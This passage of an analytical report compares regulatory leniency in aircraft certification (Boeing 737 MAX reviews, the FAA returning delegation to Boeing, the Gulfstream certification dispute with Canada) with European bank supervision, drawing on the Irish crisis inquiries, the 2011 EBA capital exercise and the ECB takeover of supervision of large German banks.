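EASA concluded that Boeing's poor methods extended beyond MCAS. Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, said the agency had carried out its own tests and had not relied on others. This was almost entirely true, but for one type of failure EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic limited its pilots' access to Boeing's engineering simulator.

The review shows that a foreign authority can find real faults when it has time and access to the manufacturer. After more than 20 months, EASA reached the same basic verdict as the FAA, with some further restrictions. This difference is only weak evidence that the FAA was lenient toward a domestic manufacturer, although after two crashes and several investigations the FAA was probably stricter than it had been in 2017.

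### Distance or rivalry

China and the EU may have grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did because Boeing is American, so a grounding would do less damage to their own industries. They may also have wanted to protect Boeing's competitors. Airbus is European, and the Chinese state-owned company COMAC was developing a rival to the 737, the C919. China was also in a tariff dispute with the United States at the time.

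The groundings can be explained without rivalry. Singapore and Australia, which do not build airliners, also suspended MAX flights on March 12, and the FAA did so a day later. EASA then cleared the MAX only ten weeks after the FAA did, which counts against the idea that it wanted to help Airbus. Boeing had not finished all the improvements EASA wanted, so EASA could have justified a longer delay.

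China fits the rivalry explanation better, because it was the first of the four to ground the MAX and the last to let it fly again. But the pandemic also reduced Chinese airlines' need for aircraft, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much of the delay was due to rivalry.

Distance from Boeing also does not fully explain why foreign authorities were stricter. EASA and Transport Canada were just as distant from Boeing in 2017, when they accepted the MAX, and Canada grounded it on the same day as the FAA. Being foreign probably made it easier to disagree with the FAA, but that made little difference until the crashes gave authorities a reason to examine the plane more closely.

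### The Joint Authorities Technical Review

The FAA also asked foreign authorities to examine its work. In June 2019 it chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The chair was Christopher Hart, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates American air accidents. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Canada and the EU. The FAA chose employees who had not worked on certifying the MAX.

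The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) makes 12 main recommendations, on which the members did not have to agree. The panel found that the FAA had followed its rule for amending an old type certificate, and that the rule worked well for separate changes but did not require a full analysis of how they interacted across the aircraft. The documents Boeing submitted did not treat MCAS as one complete function, and Boeing had not updated some of them as the design changed. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. It also had very few specialists in how pilots interact with aircraft systems.

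The panel criticized delegation less harshly than the House investigators did. It held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is involved enough. It recommended that the FAA check whether it had enough experienced engineers to oversee Boeing, and make sure that Boeing's authorized representatives could talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

The panel spent only two weeks on the certification documents and relied on briefings from Boeing and the FAA, so it may have missed things. Still, its diagnosis resembles the inspector general's 2021 conclusion. Most of the authorities on the panel were foreign, so American party politics is unlikely to explain the agreement.

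### Delegation since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required changes at the FAA and more staff for the division that oversees Boeing, according to Airfreight News. Boeing can still employ the people who check its designs, but the act requires the FAA to approve each new member of a company's delegation unit. It also prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with the members' work.

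On August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA certified the MAX-7, another variant of the aircraft. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It also said it had required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system, partly to meet the act's requirements. If this account is accurate, the FAA examined the kind of system it had failed to understand on the first MAX. But the agency was describing its own work and gave no figure for how much it had delegated.

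The FAA had separately allowed Boeing employees to issue the airworthiness certificate that every new aircraft needs before delivery. It took back this power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production problems.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for repairs and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. In June 2025 the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It found that the FAA had contributed because its enforcement and audits had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how workers documented the removal of parts.

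The aircraft was about two months old, so the FAA, not Boeing, had issued its airworthiness certificate. Moving final approval from Boeing to the FAA had not been enough to catch the missing bolts. An inspector who sees a nearly finished aircraft can easily miss a mistake hidden behind cabin panels. Frequent checks during assembly would probably help more.

The FAA used a similar argument when it began returning to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for both models from the following Monday. Eight months of data had shown comparable findings on production quality in Boeing's weeks and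 the FAA's. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency had also raised its limit on MAX production, imposed after the door-plug accident, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

The alternating weeks resemble the rotation of examiners that researchers use to test for leniency, and they are better evidence than a promise from Boeing. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the results would affect whether it got the power back. This gave it a strong reason to be careful, which weakened once the trial ended. The FAA also announced only its conclusion, not the number of defects each side had found. The trial therefore gives some support for the 2026 decision but little evidence of how strict Boeing's employees will be in a few years.

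### Gulfstream, Bombardier and the trade dispute

Gulfstream, an American maker of business jets, competes with Bombardier of Montreal. The FAA certified Gulfstream's G500 in 2018, its G600 in 2019, its G700 in 2024 and its G800 in 2025, but by January 2026 Transport Canada had approved none of them. President Donald Trump then announced that he was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada and threatened to impose a 50 percent tariff on them. He had no direct legal mandate to decertify them, according to ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft*.

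Canada approved the G500 and G600 on February 15 and had approved the G700 and G800 by February 24. Trump later claimed that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream jets for ten years in order to reserve the market for Bombardier. The ten-year figure is wrong for these models, because the FAA certified the oldest of them less than eight years before Canada did.

The delay also had a technical reason. Gradek told The Canadian Press that Transport Canada was worried about fuel freezing in cold weather. AvBrief's *Fuel Icing Issue May Be Stalling G700/800 Canadian Certification* describes an FAA exemption that gave Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to show that the G700 and G800 dealt adequately with ice in their fuel systems. Canada hesitated to accept the exemption. Gradek also attributed the slower approvals to the loss of experienced staff and stricter reviews after the MAX crashes.

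Europe approved the Gulfstream G700 and G800 before Canada did, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington*. That makes Canada's caution look unusual, though not necessarily protectionist. A proper test of home bias would compare it with how Transport Canada treated similar concerns about Bombardier's jets.

Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that American pressure had led to the approvals and pointed out that Gulfstream had already applied for them. His account is plausible for the G500 and G600. Transport Canada had approved a special condition for their electrical systems on December 10, 2025, seven weeks before Trump's threat, according to Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification*. Niles reports in *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’* that when the agency approved the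 two jets, it listed additional requirements for their fuel systems and for operation after long exposure to cold.

Canada's approval of the G700 and G800 is harder to explain without the threat. Newsday reported that it came while Gulfstream still had until the end of the year to prove to the FAA that the jets' fuel systems worked properly in icing conditions. Transport Canada may have received reassuring data in private, but the timing suggests that pressure at least hastened the decision. If so, a regulator's distance from a manufacturer does not fully protect its judgment, because the manufacturer's government can threaten the regulator's country.

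On September 7, after trade talks had collapsed, Trump made another threat, declaring that Bombardier could no longer sell aircraft in the United States. Canada had approved all four Gulfstream models by then, so certification was no longer a plausible reason. *Trump Threatens Canadian Jets, Nothing Lands* (Boulton, 2026), a blog post from early October, reports finding no official order to carry out either threat. It adds that only the head of the FAA can revoke a type certificate, and only on safety grounds. On October 19 Trump dropped the proposed sales ban, saying he no longer saw Bombardier as a purely Canadian company (Reynolds, 2026, *Trump walks back threat to ban Bombardier sales in U.S.*). Trump had used the threat of decertification to apply pressure in a trade dispute, but there is no sign that the FAA acted on it.

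## National bank supervisors under common European rules before and during the euro crisis

Researchers have more to compare in banking than in two crashes of one aircraft model. In the 2000s, more than a dozen European countries applied the same basic rules to hundreds of banks, but each country's authorities decided how strictly to interpret them.

### What a bank supervisor does

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Suppose a bank has lent out 1,000, of which 920 came from depositors and bondholders and 80 from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay 50, the owners bear the loss and everyone else gets their money back. If borrowers fail to repay 100, the bank owes more than it has. The owners cannot lose more than 80, so they have a reason to take risks whose losses would fall partly on depositors, or on the taxpayers who rescue them.

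Bank supervisors try to limit those risks. They license banks, study their financial returns and inspect their loan files. When they find a problem, they can typically order the bank to fix it, demand that it hold more capital, remove a director or withdraw its license.

Regulatory capital is the part of the owners' money that counts under the rules as able to absorb losses. A bank must hold a minimum amount, which depends on risk weights. A risk weight is the percentage of a loan that counts when the bank calculates its required capital, and it is lower for safer assets. In Ireland in 2005, for example, the weight for a home mortgage was 50 percent, so a mortgage of €100,000 counted as €50,000. The bank needed core capital, the most reliable kind, equal to 4 percent of that, or €2,000. In 2007 new EU rules lowered the basic weight to 35 percent, which reduces the requirement for the same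 mortgage to €1,400. Whoever sets the weights can therefore lower a capital requirement considerably without changing the 4 percent.

### Common rules with 152 national choices

An EU directive sets goals that member countries must meet through their own laws. In 2006 the EU adopted two directives on bank capital, together called the Capital Requirements Directive, to implement Basel II, an international agreement. A committee of European supervisors counted 152 provisions, known as national options and discretions, that left something for national authorities to decide.

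One option let the authorities decide when a loan counted as in default at banks that used their own models to estimate risk. They could set the limit at 90 days without payment or wait as long as 180. Another option let a supervisor give a bank a risk weight of zero on loans that a government had guaranteed, so the bank needed no capital for them.

There were legitimate reasons to leave these choices open, since banking systems differed between countries and the options were supposed to let safer banks benefit from lighter requirements. But the EU had wanted common rules partly to keep countries from relaxing requirements to help their own banks compete, and 152 options left them plenty of room to do so.

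*Rules and discretion(s) in prudential regulation and supervision* (Maddaloni and Scopelliti, 2019) divides the options into regulatory flexibility, which eases a rule for every bank in the country, and supervisory discretion, which lets the supervisor ease a rule for individual banks. A training exemption for an AI developer would be a form of supervisory discretion, since an approver would grant it to one firm at a time.

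### Did banks under easier rules fare worse?

Maddaloni and Scopelliti, economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), studied whether banks in countries that had chosen more lenient options were more likely to need rescuing in the financial crisis. They dropped the options that were due to expire, which left 87, and scored each country on which of these it had adopted. Most options that eased a rule added half a point or a full point, depending on how important supervisors and banks considered them. The few that made a rule stricter subtracted half a point. The researchers then doubled the points in the areas that matter most for capital, such as the definition of capital itself. One point on the final score therefore corresponds only roughly to one lenient option.

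The data cover 696 banks with at least €5 billion in assets each, in 17 countries, and show which ones received public support between February 2008 and December 2010. Support took the form of new capital, a guarantee of the bank's debts, protection against losses on its assets, or emergency access to cash. About one bank in six received some. The main estimate uses 546 of the banks, in 14 countries. It leaves out Denmark and the Netherlands, whose choices were not on record, and Luxembourg, where many banks were subsidiaries of foreign groups that their home governments supported.

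Each additional point went with a 0.44 percentage point higher chance of needing support, after adjusting for the bank's size and profitability and for national economic conditions such as growth and interest rates. The most lenient country scored 22 points more than the strictest, so the estimated gap between them is

22 × 0.44 = 9.7 percentage points.

That is large compared with an average chance of 16 percent, but the margin of error is wide, from almost zero to nearly 0.9 points for each point on the score. The link was also clearer for debt guarantees than for capital injections, for which the estimate was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

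All the banks in a country share one score, so the comparison rests on 14 countries more than on 546 banks, and any other difference between lenient and strict countries could explain the results. Maddaloni and Scopelliti acknowledge that they cannot clearly establish causation, and that the options may have written older national habits into law. Their score for supervisory discretion measures the powers supervisors had, not how often they used them, so a country could score high even if its supervisor turned down every request.

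Some of the results do not link discretion to weaker banks. Where supervisors had more discretion, banks held more liquid assets, which they could sell quickly in an emergency, and loans made up a smaller share of their total assets. The lending associated with supervisory discretion was linked to a lower chance of needing support, while the lending associated with regulatory flexibility was linked to a higher one. A companion article, *Prudential regulation, national differences and banking stability* (Maddaloni and Scopelliti, 2019), suggests that a bank may behave more prudently if it has to satisfy a supervisor before it gets easier treatment. This is an argument for case-by-case decisions, but such decisions also give each bank a reason to lobby for its own waiver, and the banks that lobby best may not be the safest.

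The extra liquid assets were mainly government bonds, so they were less reassuring than they look. Large bond holdings associated with either kind of leniency were also associated with a higher chance of needing support. One possible explanation is that governments encouraged domestic banks to buy their debt and supervisors with enough discretion helped. The researchers could not test this because they did not know which governments' bonds each bank held. If it is right, supervisors were lenient more to help their own government borrow than to help the banks, a motive that capture theories tend to overlook.

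### Ireland

The Irish inquiries show what supervisors were thinking, which a score cannot do. Irish banks had borrowed heavily abroad to lend to property developers and home buyers. Property prices started to fall in 2007, and in September 2008 the government had to guarantee the banks' debts. *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010), a report requested by the finance minister, gives the most detailed account of the supervisors' part in this. Patrick Honohan became governor of the central bank after the crisis, so he was investigating his own institution but not his own decisions. His team read internal files and conducted about 120 hours of interviews.

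From 2003 a largely separate part of the central bank, the Financial Regulator, supervised the banks. Its inspectors found that 35 percent of the property development loans approved at one bank were exceptions to the bank's own lending policy. In December 2007 inspectors examined how five banks were handling loans to five big developers. One bank had underestimated a developer's debt to a second bank by about €1 billion. Another bank had counted more than €100 million of its own lending to a developer as part of that developer's wealth. All the banks said they had no concerns about repayment, and the inspection's closing meetings lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

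The Financial Regulator seldom did much about the problems it found. A long-standing rule limited a bank's loans to any one sector to twice the bank's own funds, but supervisors noted violations without acting on them. In August 2000 a central bank official reported failings at every level of one institution and recommended tough action. For the next eight years supervisors wrote to the institution, received assurances, and then found the same or similar problems again. Before 2008, they did not penalize a single bank for breaking prudential rules, which are meant to keep banks sound.

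This was forbearance, since the supervisors knew about the breaches. But they do not seem to have knowingly protected insolvent banks. Honohan and colleagues concluded that the staff never believed any bank was in serious underlying difficulty, even as the crisis approached. Inspectors mostly checked whether a bank had proper procedures, and did not try to estimate how much it would lose if property prices fell. *Misjudging Risk* (2011), the report of the Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland, is harsher. It concluded that the problems at the two most reckless lenders, Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide, were easy to see, and that the authorities had enough information to act more decisively. The two accounts are compatible, because officials can have all the relevant facts on file and still not recognize that a bank is in serious trouble.

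A shortage of staff explains some of this. In 2005 three people supervised both Bank of Ireland and Anglo Irish Bank, and two others covered Allied Irish Banks and another large lender. The banking department had 48 employees in 2008, about three more than in 2003, although the assets of the banks it oversaw had grown from €575 billion to €1.4 trillion. Yet Honohan and colleagues doubted that extra staff would have made much difference if supervisors had kept relying on persuasion.

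Deference to the banks probably mattered more. When junior supervisors made intrusive demands, banks could complain to senior officials, who sometimes set the demands aside, much as FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging. The Financial Regulator also dropped two proposals after the industry lobbied against them. One was a code of corporate governance. The other, which the finance ministry also had concerns about, would have made directors certify that their bank complied with the rules. Honohan and colleagues write that this deference might partly have amounted to regulatory capture. The commission put more weight on groupthink. Few people in the banks or the authorities questioned the boom, and some of those the commission interviewed thought they could have lost their jobs if they had kept dissenting.

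The Oireachtas' *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of an Irish parliamentary inquiry, calls the Financial Regulator's approach "light touch" and non-intrusive. The agency's managers had rejected the label "light touch" and preferred "principles-based", meaning that they relied on well-run banks to apply general principles sensibly.

Officials also worried that Irish-controlled banks would lose market share under strict rules. This is the most direct evidence so far of a motive for home bias, because the worry was about who owned the banks rather than how safe they were. It was a poor reason to avoid strict rules, because the Financial Regulator supervised lenders with more than 96 percent of the mortgage market, and nearly all foreign-controlled banks operated through Irish subsidiaries that would have faced the same rules. And if foreign lenders had taken over some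 of the property lending, the Irish banks might have been in better shape when prices fell.

It is less clear that the motive led the Financial Regulator to treat domestic and foreign banks differently. Foreign-owned banks in Ireland also seem to have lowered their lending standards, as the commission inferred from their losses, and there is no sign that the regulator was tougher on them. The law also required the agency to promote the Irish financial industry as long as this did not endanger stability. Much of this promotion was meant to attract international firms, so it gave officials a reason to accommodate foreign firms as well as domestic ones.

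A more distant supervisor might not have been stricter. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed the Irish financial system in 2006 to look for weaknesses in supervision and stability policy, and its report was relatively glowing. The IMF did not have the inspectors' day-to-day contact with the banks, so its review is not a fair test of what a European supervisor with full powers would have done. But it is some evidence that closeness to the banks was not the only problem.

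On one occasion Ireland used a national discretion to be stricter than its neighbors. It was the only EU country to give speculative loans on commercial property a risk weight of 150 percent. A banking industry group called this unwarranted, and the Financial Regulator went ahead anyway. The change raised the core capital for such a loan from 4 to 6 percent. Honohan and colleagues use a simple example to show how far short that fell. Take a property that costs €100 million now and will be worth €120 million next year if the boom continues, which has a probability of 75 percent, and €50 million if it ends. A bank lends €70 million against it at 9 percent interest. In a boom it gets back €76.3 million, and in a bust it gets only the €50 million. On average it receives

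0.75 × 76.3 + 0.25 × 50 = €69.7 million,

which is slightly less than it lent. In a bust it loses around 30 percent of the loan, so it would need capital of about 30 percent, and that corresponds to a risk weight of 750 percent. The new weight also came too late, because it took full effect only in 2008 and developers made few large speculative deals after the middle of 2007.

### Spain and the problem of counting rescues

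Spain had a property boom too, and a larger share of its banks needed support than in Ireland. The figures that Maddaloni and Scopelliti collected show how differently the crisis struck each country:

| Country | Banks in the sample | Banks that received support | Their share of the sample's bank assets in that country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 95 | 29 (31%) | 20% |
| Ireland | 21 | 5 (24%) | 51% |
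| France | 54 | 11 (20%) | 84% |
| Germany | 164 | 11 (7%) | 30% |
| Italy | 87 | 4 (5%) | 14% |

All 29 Spanish banks received new capital, but together they held only a fifth of the assets, so the trouble was mostly among smaller banks. In Ireland the five supported banks held half of the assets. The figures stop at the end of 2010, before the euro crisis peaked, so they miss banks that got into difficulty later.

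Rescues are weak evidence about supervision. To find forbearance in Spain, we would have to know whether supervisors recognized the danger and let it pass, which we can't learn from the number of rescues. Governments also differ in how readily they support banks, and this affects the outcome that Maddaloni and Scopelliti are trying to explain. In the French row, banks with 84 percent of the assets received support, a far higher share than in Ireland, but that is not evidence that French supervisors did worse.

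### The 2011 capital exercise

A later episode allows a better test. On October 26, 2011, the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU body that sets standards for national supervisors, told 61 large banks to raise their core capital to at least 9 percent of risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012, up from the previous minimum of 5 percent. Banks and analysts had not expected such a large increase. Each bank had to submit a plan to its national supervisor, who decided whether to accept the proposed measures. This is closer to a training limit with national exemptions than anything in aviation, because an international body set one number and national officials decided how firms could meet it.

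The ratio works like this:

core capital ratio = (book equity − regulatory adjustments) / risk-weighted assets

Book equity is the owners' stake as the bank's accountants measure it. Regulatory adjustments remove items that may be worth little when the bank is in trouble. One is goodwill, the amount a bank paid for another company beyond the value of that company's separate assets. Another is deferred tax assets. These are mainly past losses that the bank can use to reduce future tax bills, so they are worthless if it never makes another profit.

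Suppose a bank has equity of 100, adjustments of 30 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000. Its ratio is

(100 − 30) / 1,000 = 7%.

It could reach 9 percent by raising 20 from shareholders, or by shrinking its risk-weighted assets by about 222. But if it can get its adjustments down to 10, the ratio becomes

(100 − 10) / 1,000 = 9%,

and the bank has no more equity than before.

Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, examined how much of this went on. They compared banks in the exercise with other European banks between 2010 and 2012. After they excluded some banks, for instance those that other banks had bought or that had already received government capital, 48 banks in the exercise and 143 others remained. The table splits the average change in the core capital ratio into its sources, in percentage points:

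| | Banks in the exercise | Other banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio in 2010 | 9.86% | 11.43% |
| Change due to book equity | +0.61 | +1.84 |
| Change due to regulatory adjustments | +0.80 | −0.32 |
| Change due to risk-weighted assets | +0.60 | −0.59 |
| Ratio in 2012 | 11.88% | 12.37% |

The average bank in the exercise raised its capital ratio by 2.02 percentage points, of which 0.80 came from smaller adjustments. Banks outside the exercise, which did not have to reach 9 percent, improved their ratios entirely by building up equity.

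Gropp and colleagues then made a difference-in-differences comparison, as in the earlier dairy example. Banks in the exercise cut their adjustments, relative to other banks in the same country, by an amount equal to 11 percent of their 2010 equity. For the bank in the example, that would mean a cut from 30 to 19. Banks that started with less capital cut more. The two groups had moved in parallel before the exercise, and there was no such gap in 2008–2010 or 2012–2014. The main weakness is that the EBA chose each country's largest banks, which were on average about 18 times the size of the others. The researchers matched similar banks in four ways and got estimates of about the same size each time, although one was not statistically significant.

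Smaller adjustments can reflect better capital, for example when a bank sells a doubtful asset for cash. But in that case the banks should also have become safer, and Gropp and colleagues found no sign of that. The price of insuring the banks' debt against default did not fall relative to other banks, though the comparison included only 11 banks outside the exercise. An accounting measure of how far a bank is from insolvency got worse for the weakest banks in the exercise. Without the adjustments, the banks' ratio of equity to risk-weighted assets did not rise significantly faster than that of other banks. Much of the reported improvement therefore seems not to have been real.

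### What national authorities did to help

The effect was by far the largest in Portugal and Italy, and smaller but statistically significant in Austria, Germany, France, Norway and Slovenia. When Gropp and colleagues separated out Italy and Portugal and adjusted for other differences between banks, the average effect in the remaining countries was no longer distinguishable from zero. However, weakly capitalized banks in those countries still cut their adjustments significantly.

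The Italian government changed the tax treatment of goodwill. Writing down goodwill normally leaves a bank's capital ratio unchanged. If the bank in the example writes off goodwill of 20, its adjustments fall from 30 to 10, but its equity also falls, from 100 to 80, and the ratio stays at 7 percent. If the law lets the bank deduct the loss from its taxable profits, and the tax rate is 25 percent, it saves 5 in tax. Its equity is then 85 and its ratio 7.5 percent. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, reported that the new law had added 0.52 percentage points to its ratio. A second decree let banks convert deferred tax assets into tax credits guaranteed by the government, so they no longer had to deduct those assets from their equity. The government was soon guaranteeing about 60 percent of the deferred tax assets of the Italian banks in the exercise.

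Portugal, Italy and Slovenia also backed hybrid securities, which have features of both debt and shares. These are not part of book equity but can count as regulatory capital, so they affect the ratio in the same way as smaller adjustments. The governments often said openly that they did this to meet the EBA's target.

The Spanish bank BBVA wrote down its American business by €1.5 billion, and the tax treatment of goodwill added €400 million to its core capital. But Gropp and colleagues did not report a significant overall effect for Spain. A country that had recently rescued many banks did not necessarily give them the most help in meeting this target.

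Gropp and colleagues call all of these measures forbearance, but the label fits some better than others. Italy's goodwill decree cannot have been a response to the EBA's surprise announcement, because it dates from July 2011, more than three months earlier. Parliaments and finance ministries, not supervisors, were responsible for most of the measures. Hybrid securities that a government pays for bring in real money that can absorb losses, even if it comes from taxpayers. Forbearance is still plausible because national supervisors had to approve the banks' plans. The EBA had recommended that banks first use private money, such as retained profits, reduced bonuses and new shares. In its final report, it said that smaller deductions and similar measures contributed €25.5 billion, compared with €50 billion of new core capital at the banks that had started below the target.

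### Forbearance without evidence of capture

If large banks had captured their supervisors, the biggest bank in each country should have received the most generous treatment. Gropp and colleagues found instead that the largest national banks relied somewhat less on smaller adjustments than other banks did. This is evidence against capture by national champions, but not against every kind of capture. The test would not detect a supervisor who had come to share the outlook of the whole industry and was lenient to small banks too.

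Upcoming elections made no detectable difference. There was also little evidence that governments helped banks on paper because they could not afford to put capital into them.

Two other factors were associated with larger cuts in adjustments. The first was the national supervisor's power, measured by an index of the actions the law allowed it to take. A supervisor can use stronger powers to help a bank comply on paper, as well as to supervise it more strictly. The second was the risk of a credit squeeze. Where the share of banks expecting to tighten their lending standards in the next quarter was 10 percentage points higher, banks in the exercise cut their adjustments by a further 5 percent of equity. That share was highest in Italy and zero in Spain.

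The most likely explanation is that national authorities feared for their own economies. A bank that has to raise its capital ratio quickly may stop lending, which would hurt the local firms that depend on it within months, whereas a bank with too little capital may survive for years. The authorities could have had this motive without any pressure from bankers, as could the American state examiners who were apparently concerned about local unemployment.

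The evidence for this motive is much weaker than the evidence that banks cut their adjustments. Gropp and colleagues had only 18 countries to distinguish between several explanations, and they warn against a strong causal interpretation. Italy had both the greatest fear of a credit squeeze and one of the largest effects, so it may account for much of the pattern.

The exercise also cannot show home bias, because it did not compare how an authority treated domestic and foreign banks. It fits local leniency better, since the authorities closest to the banks accepted measures that did little to make the banks safer. But no European supervisor ruled on the same plans, and national and European supervisors could be compared only after the ECB began supervising the largest euro-area banks directly in 2014.

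## The transfer of large euro-area banks to European supervision

On November 4, 2014, the ECB took over direct supervision of about 130 banks, which held roughly 85 percent of the euro area's bank assets. Smaller banks stayed with their national supervisors, and the same rules applied to both groups. Researchers could therefore compare banks that had changed supervisors with banks that had not, in the same country and at the same time.

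### How the Single Supervisory Mechanism works

Euro-area leaders agreed to create the Single Supervisory Mechanism, made up of the ECB and the national supervisors, in June 2012, after national authorities had dealt with the financial crisis in an uncoordinated way. The ECB directly supervises any bank with more than €30 billion in assets. According to *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019), a smaller bank also qualifies if it has assets worth more than 20 percent of its country's GDP, ranks among the country's three largest banks, does a lot of business across borders, or has sought help from a European rescue fund.

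Each of these banks has its own supervisory team, led by an ECB coordinator who cannot be a national of the bank's home country. A deputy comes from the home country's authority, and the other members come from both institutions. If the bank has substantial business in other euro-area countries, their authorities send people too. The ECB's Supervisory Board, on which every national authority has a seat, decides on capital requirements and penalties. National supervisors thus still do much of the daily work but no longer make the final decisions about their own large banks.

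National authorities kept even more of the work than the ECB had planned, because it had underestimated how many staff it would need. For some of the smaller banks it took over, the supervisory team's coordinator came from the ECB and everyone else from the home authority.

### Risk weights and banks' own models

Regulators fixed the risk weight for the Irish mortgages described earlier, but many large banks calculate risk weights with their own statistical models. These banks estimate the probability that each company they lend to will default within 12 months, and a formula in the rules turns this estimate into a risk weight. Some banks also estimate how much they would lose if the company defaulted.

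Collateral, which the bank can seize if the borrower does not pay, has a risk weight of its own. Suppose it covers 40 percent of a loan and has a weight of 20 percent, while the borrower's weight is 70 percent. The weight for the whole loan is

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50%.

With a risk weight of 50 percent, a €100 million loan counts as €50 million. A bank that has to hold capital equal to 10.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets needs €5.25 million for it. With a risk weight of 57 percent, it would need about €5.99 million, or 14 percent more. Optimistic estimates of risk therefore let a bank lend more with the same capital.

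Supervisors are supposed to keep these estimates accurate. They approve each model, review it every year, and can order the bank to make its estimates more cautious or to distinguish better between good and bad borrowers. Much of this requires judgment, because nobody knows a company's true probability of default. A lenient supervisor can accept a low estimate without breaking any rule, so risk weights are a good place to look for leniency.

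### One borrower, two banks

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) uses data from Germany's credit register. Every quarter, German banks report their larger loans to the register, along with the borrower's name, the risk weight, the estimated probability of default and any losses. The study covers all 43 German banks that used their own models, from 2008 to 2017. The ECB took over supervision of 29 of them. The other 14 stayed under the national supervisors, the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and BaFin (its financial regulator).

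Comparing the two groups' average risk weights would not reveal much, because large and small banks lend to different companies. Haselmann and colleagues therefore concentrated on companies that borrowed from at least one bank in each group. Suppose a machine maker borrows from Bank A, which moves to the ECB, and Bank B, which does not. Before the transfer, Bank A gives its loan a risk weight of 45 percent and Bank B gives its loan 52 percent. Then the company loses a big customer, and both banks raise the weight to 55 percent. The company's troubles affect both banks, so the difference between the two increases isolates the effect of the transfer:

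(55 − 45) − (55 − 52) = 7 percentage points.

The borrower's risk cancels out. So does any lasting difference between the two loans, for example if Bank B has always had worse collateral.

Risk weights at the transferred banks rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to the other banks. Two less strict versions of the comparison gave 7.3 and 9.9 points. The transferred banks' average risk weight had been about 47 percent, so the 7.1-point increase meant about 15 percent more capital for the same loans.

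Risk weights could also have risen because the loans themselves became riskier, for instance if large banks had started to accept less collateral. In that case their losses should have risen too, but Haselmann and colleagues found no change in losses relative to the other banks.

Reported default probabilities offer another check, because they concern the company rather than the terms of the loan, so two banks should give roughly the same figure for the same company. After the transfer, the ECB's banks raised theirs by 4.1 percent relative to the others, which would turn a default probability of 1.70 percent into about 1.77 percent. Even if risk weights rose in full proportion, that would add only about 2 percentage points to an average weight of 47 percent. Haselmann and colleagues treat default probabilities as the main reason for the higher risk weights, but based on their figures, more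 than half of the increase seems to have come from something else, perhaps higher estimates of the losses after a default.

The transferred banks were much larger than the others, with average assets of €205 billion against €24 billion, so the result may reflect something else that happened to large banks in 2014. But the increase was still 6.0 points without the seven largest banks, and 4.1 points among banks with less than €50 billion in assets. The researchers also tested a false threshold of €15 billion among banks that had stayed with national supervisors, and found no effect. The study is still based on only 43 banks, and no bank had both supervisors during the same period, as American banks do when state and federal examiners take turns.

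### The advantage of large banks before 2014

The higher risk weights show that the ECB was stricter, but it might have been too strict. To find out, Haselmann and colleagues compared what large and small banks reported about the same companies, first while national regulators still supervised all the banks and then in the years after the transfer.

| Large banks compared with smaller ones, same borrower | 2012–2014 | 2015–2017 |
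| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk weight | 8.2 points lower | no significant difference |
| Reported default probability | 2.2% lower | no significant difference |
| Losses, as a share of the loan | 0.6 points higher | no significant difference |

Before 2014, large banks held less capital against loans to the same companies than other banks did, and lost more on them. This suggests that the national supervisors had been too generous to large banks. Comparisons of two inspectors usually lack separate evidence like these losses. The true difference in losses may have been larger, because banks have reasons to delay reporting them.

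The last row of the table shows that large banks' extra losses disappeared after the transfer, which is somewhat awkward for the study because its main test found no change in losses. Haselmann and colleagues suggest that large banks changed the terms of their loans, but they had used the stable losses to argue that the terms stayed the same. Both results could be right if large banks let some of their worst loans end and made better new ones, because the main test follows loans that existed both before and after the transfer.

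The reason for the national supervisors' leniency is less clear. Haselmann and colleagues consider two motives. Supervisors who hope for a job in banking, or who give in to lobbying, would favor large banks, which have more to offer, while those who worry about the local economy would favor troubled banks. The supervisors gave large banks an advantage but treated banks with above-average loan losses like any others, so the researchers prefer the self-interested explanation.

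That would be regulatory capture, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study has no data on lobbying or officials' later careers. Supervisors may have trusted large banks because those banks had more elaborate models and more experience with them, much as the FDA seems to trust drug companies it knows well. And a bank with above-average losses may be far from failure, so a supervisor would have little reason to protect it for the sake of the local economy. Gropp and colleagues found a different pattern in the 2011 capital exercise. The largest bank in each country relied less than others on doubtful capital, and fear of a credit squeeze seemed to matter more. The two studies examined different kinds of leniency, so both could be right.

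### Teams with fewer domestic supervisors

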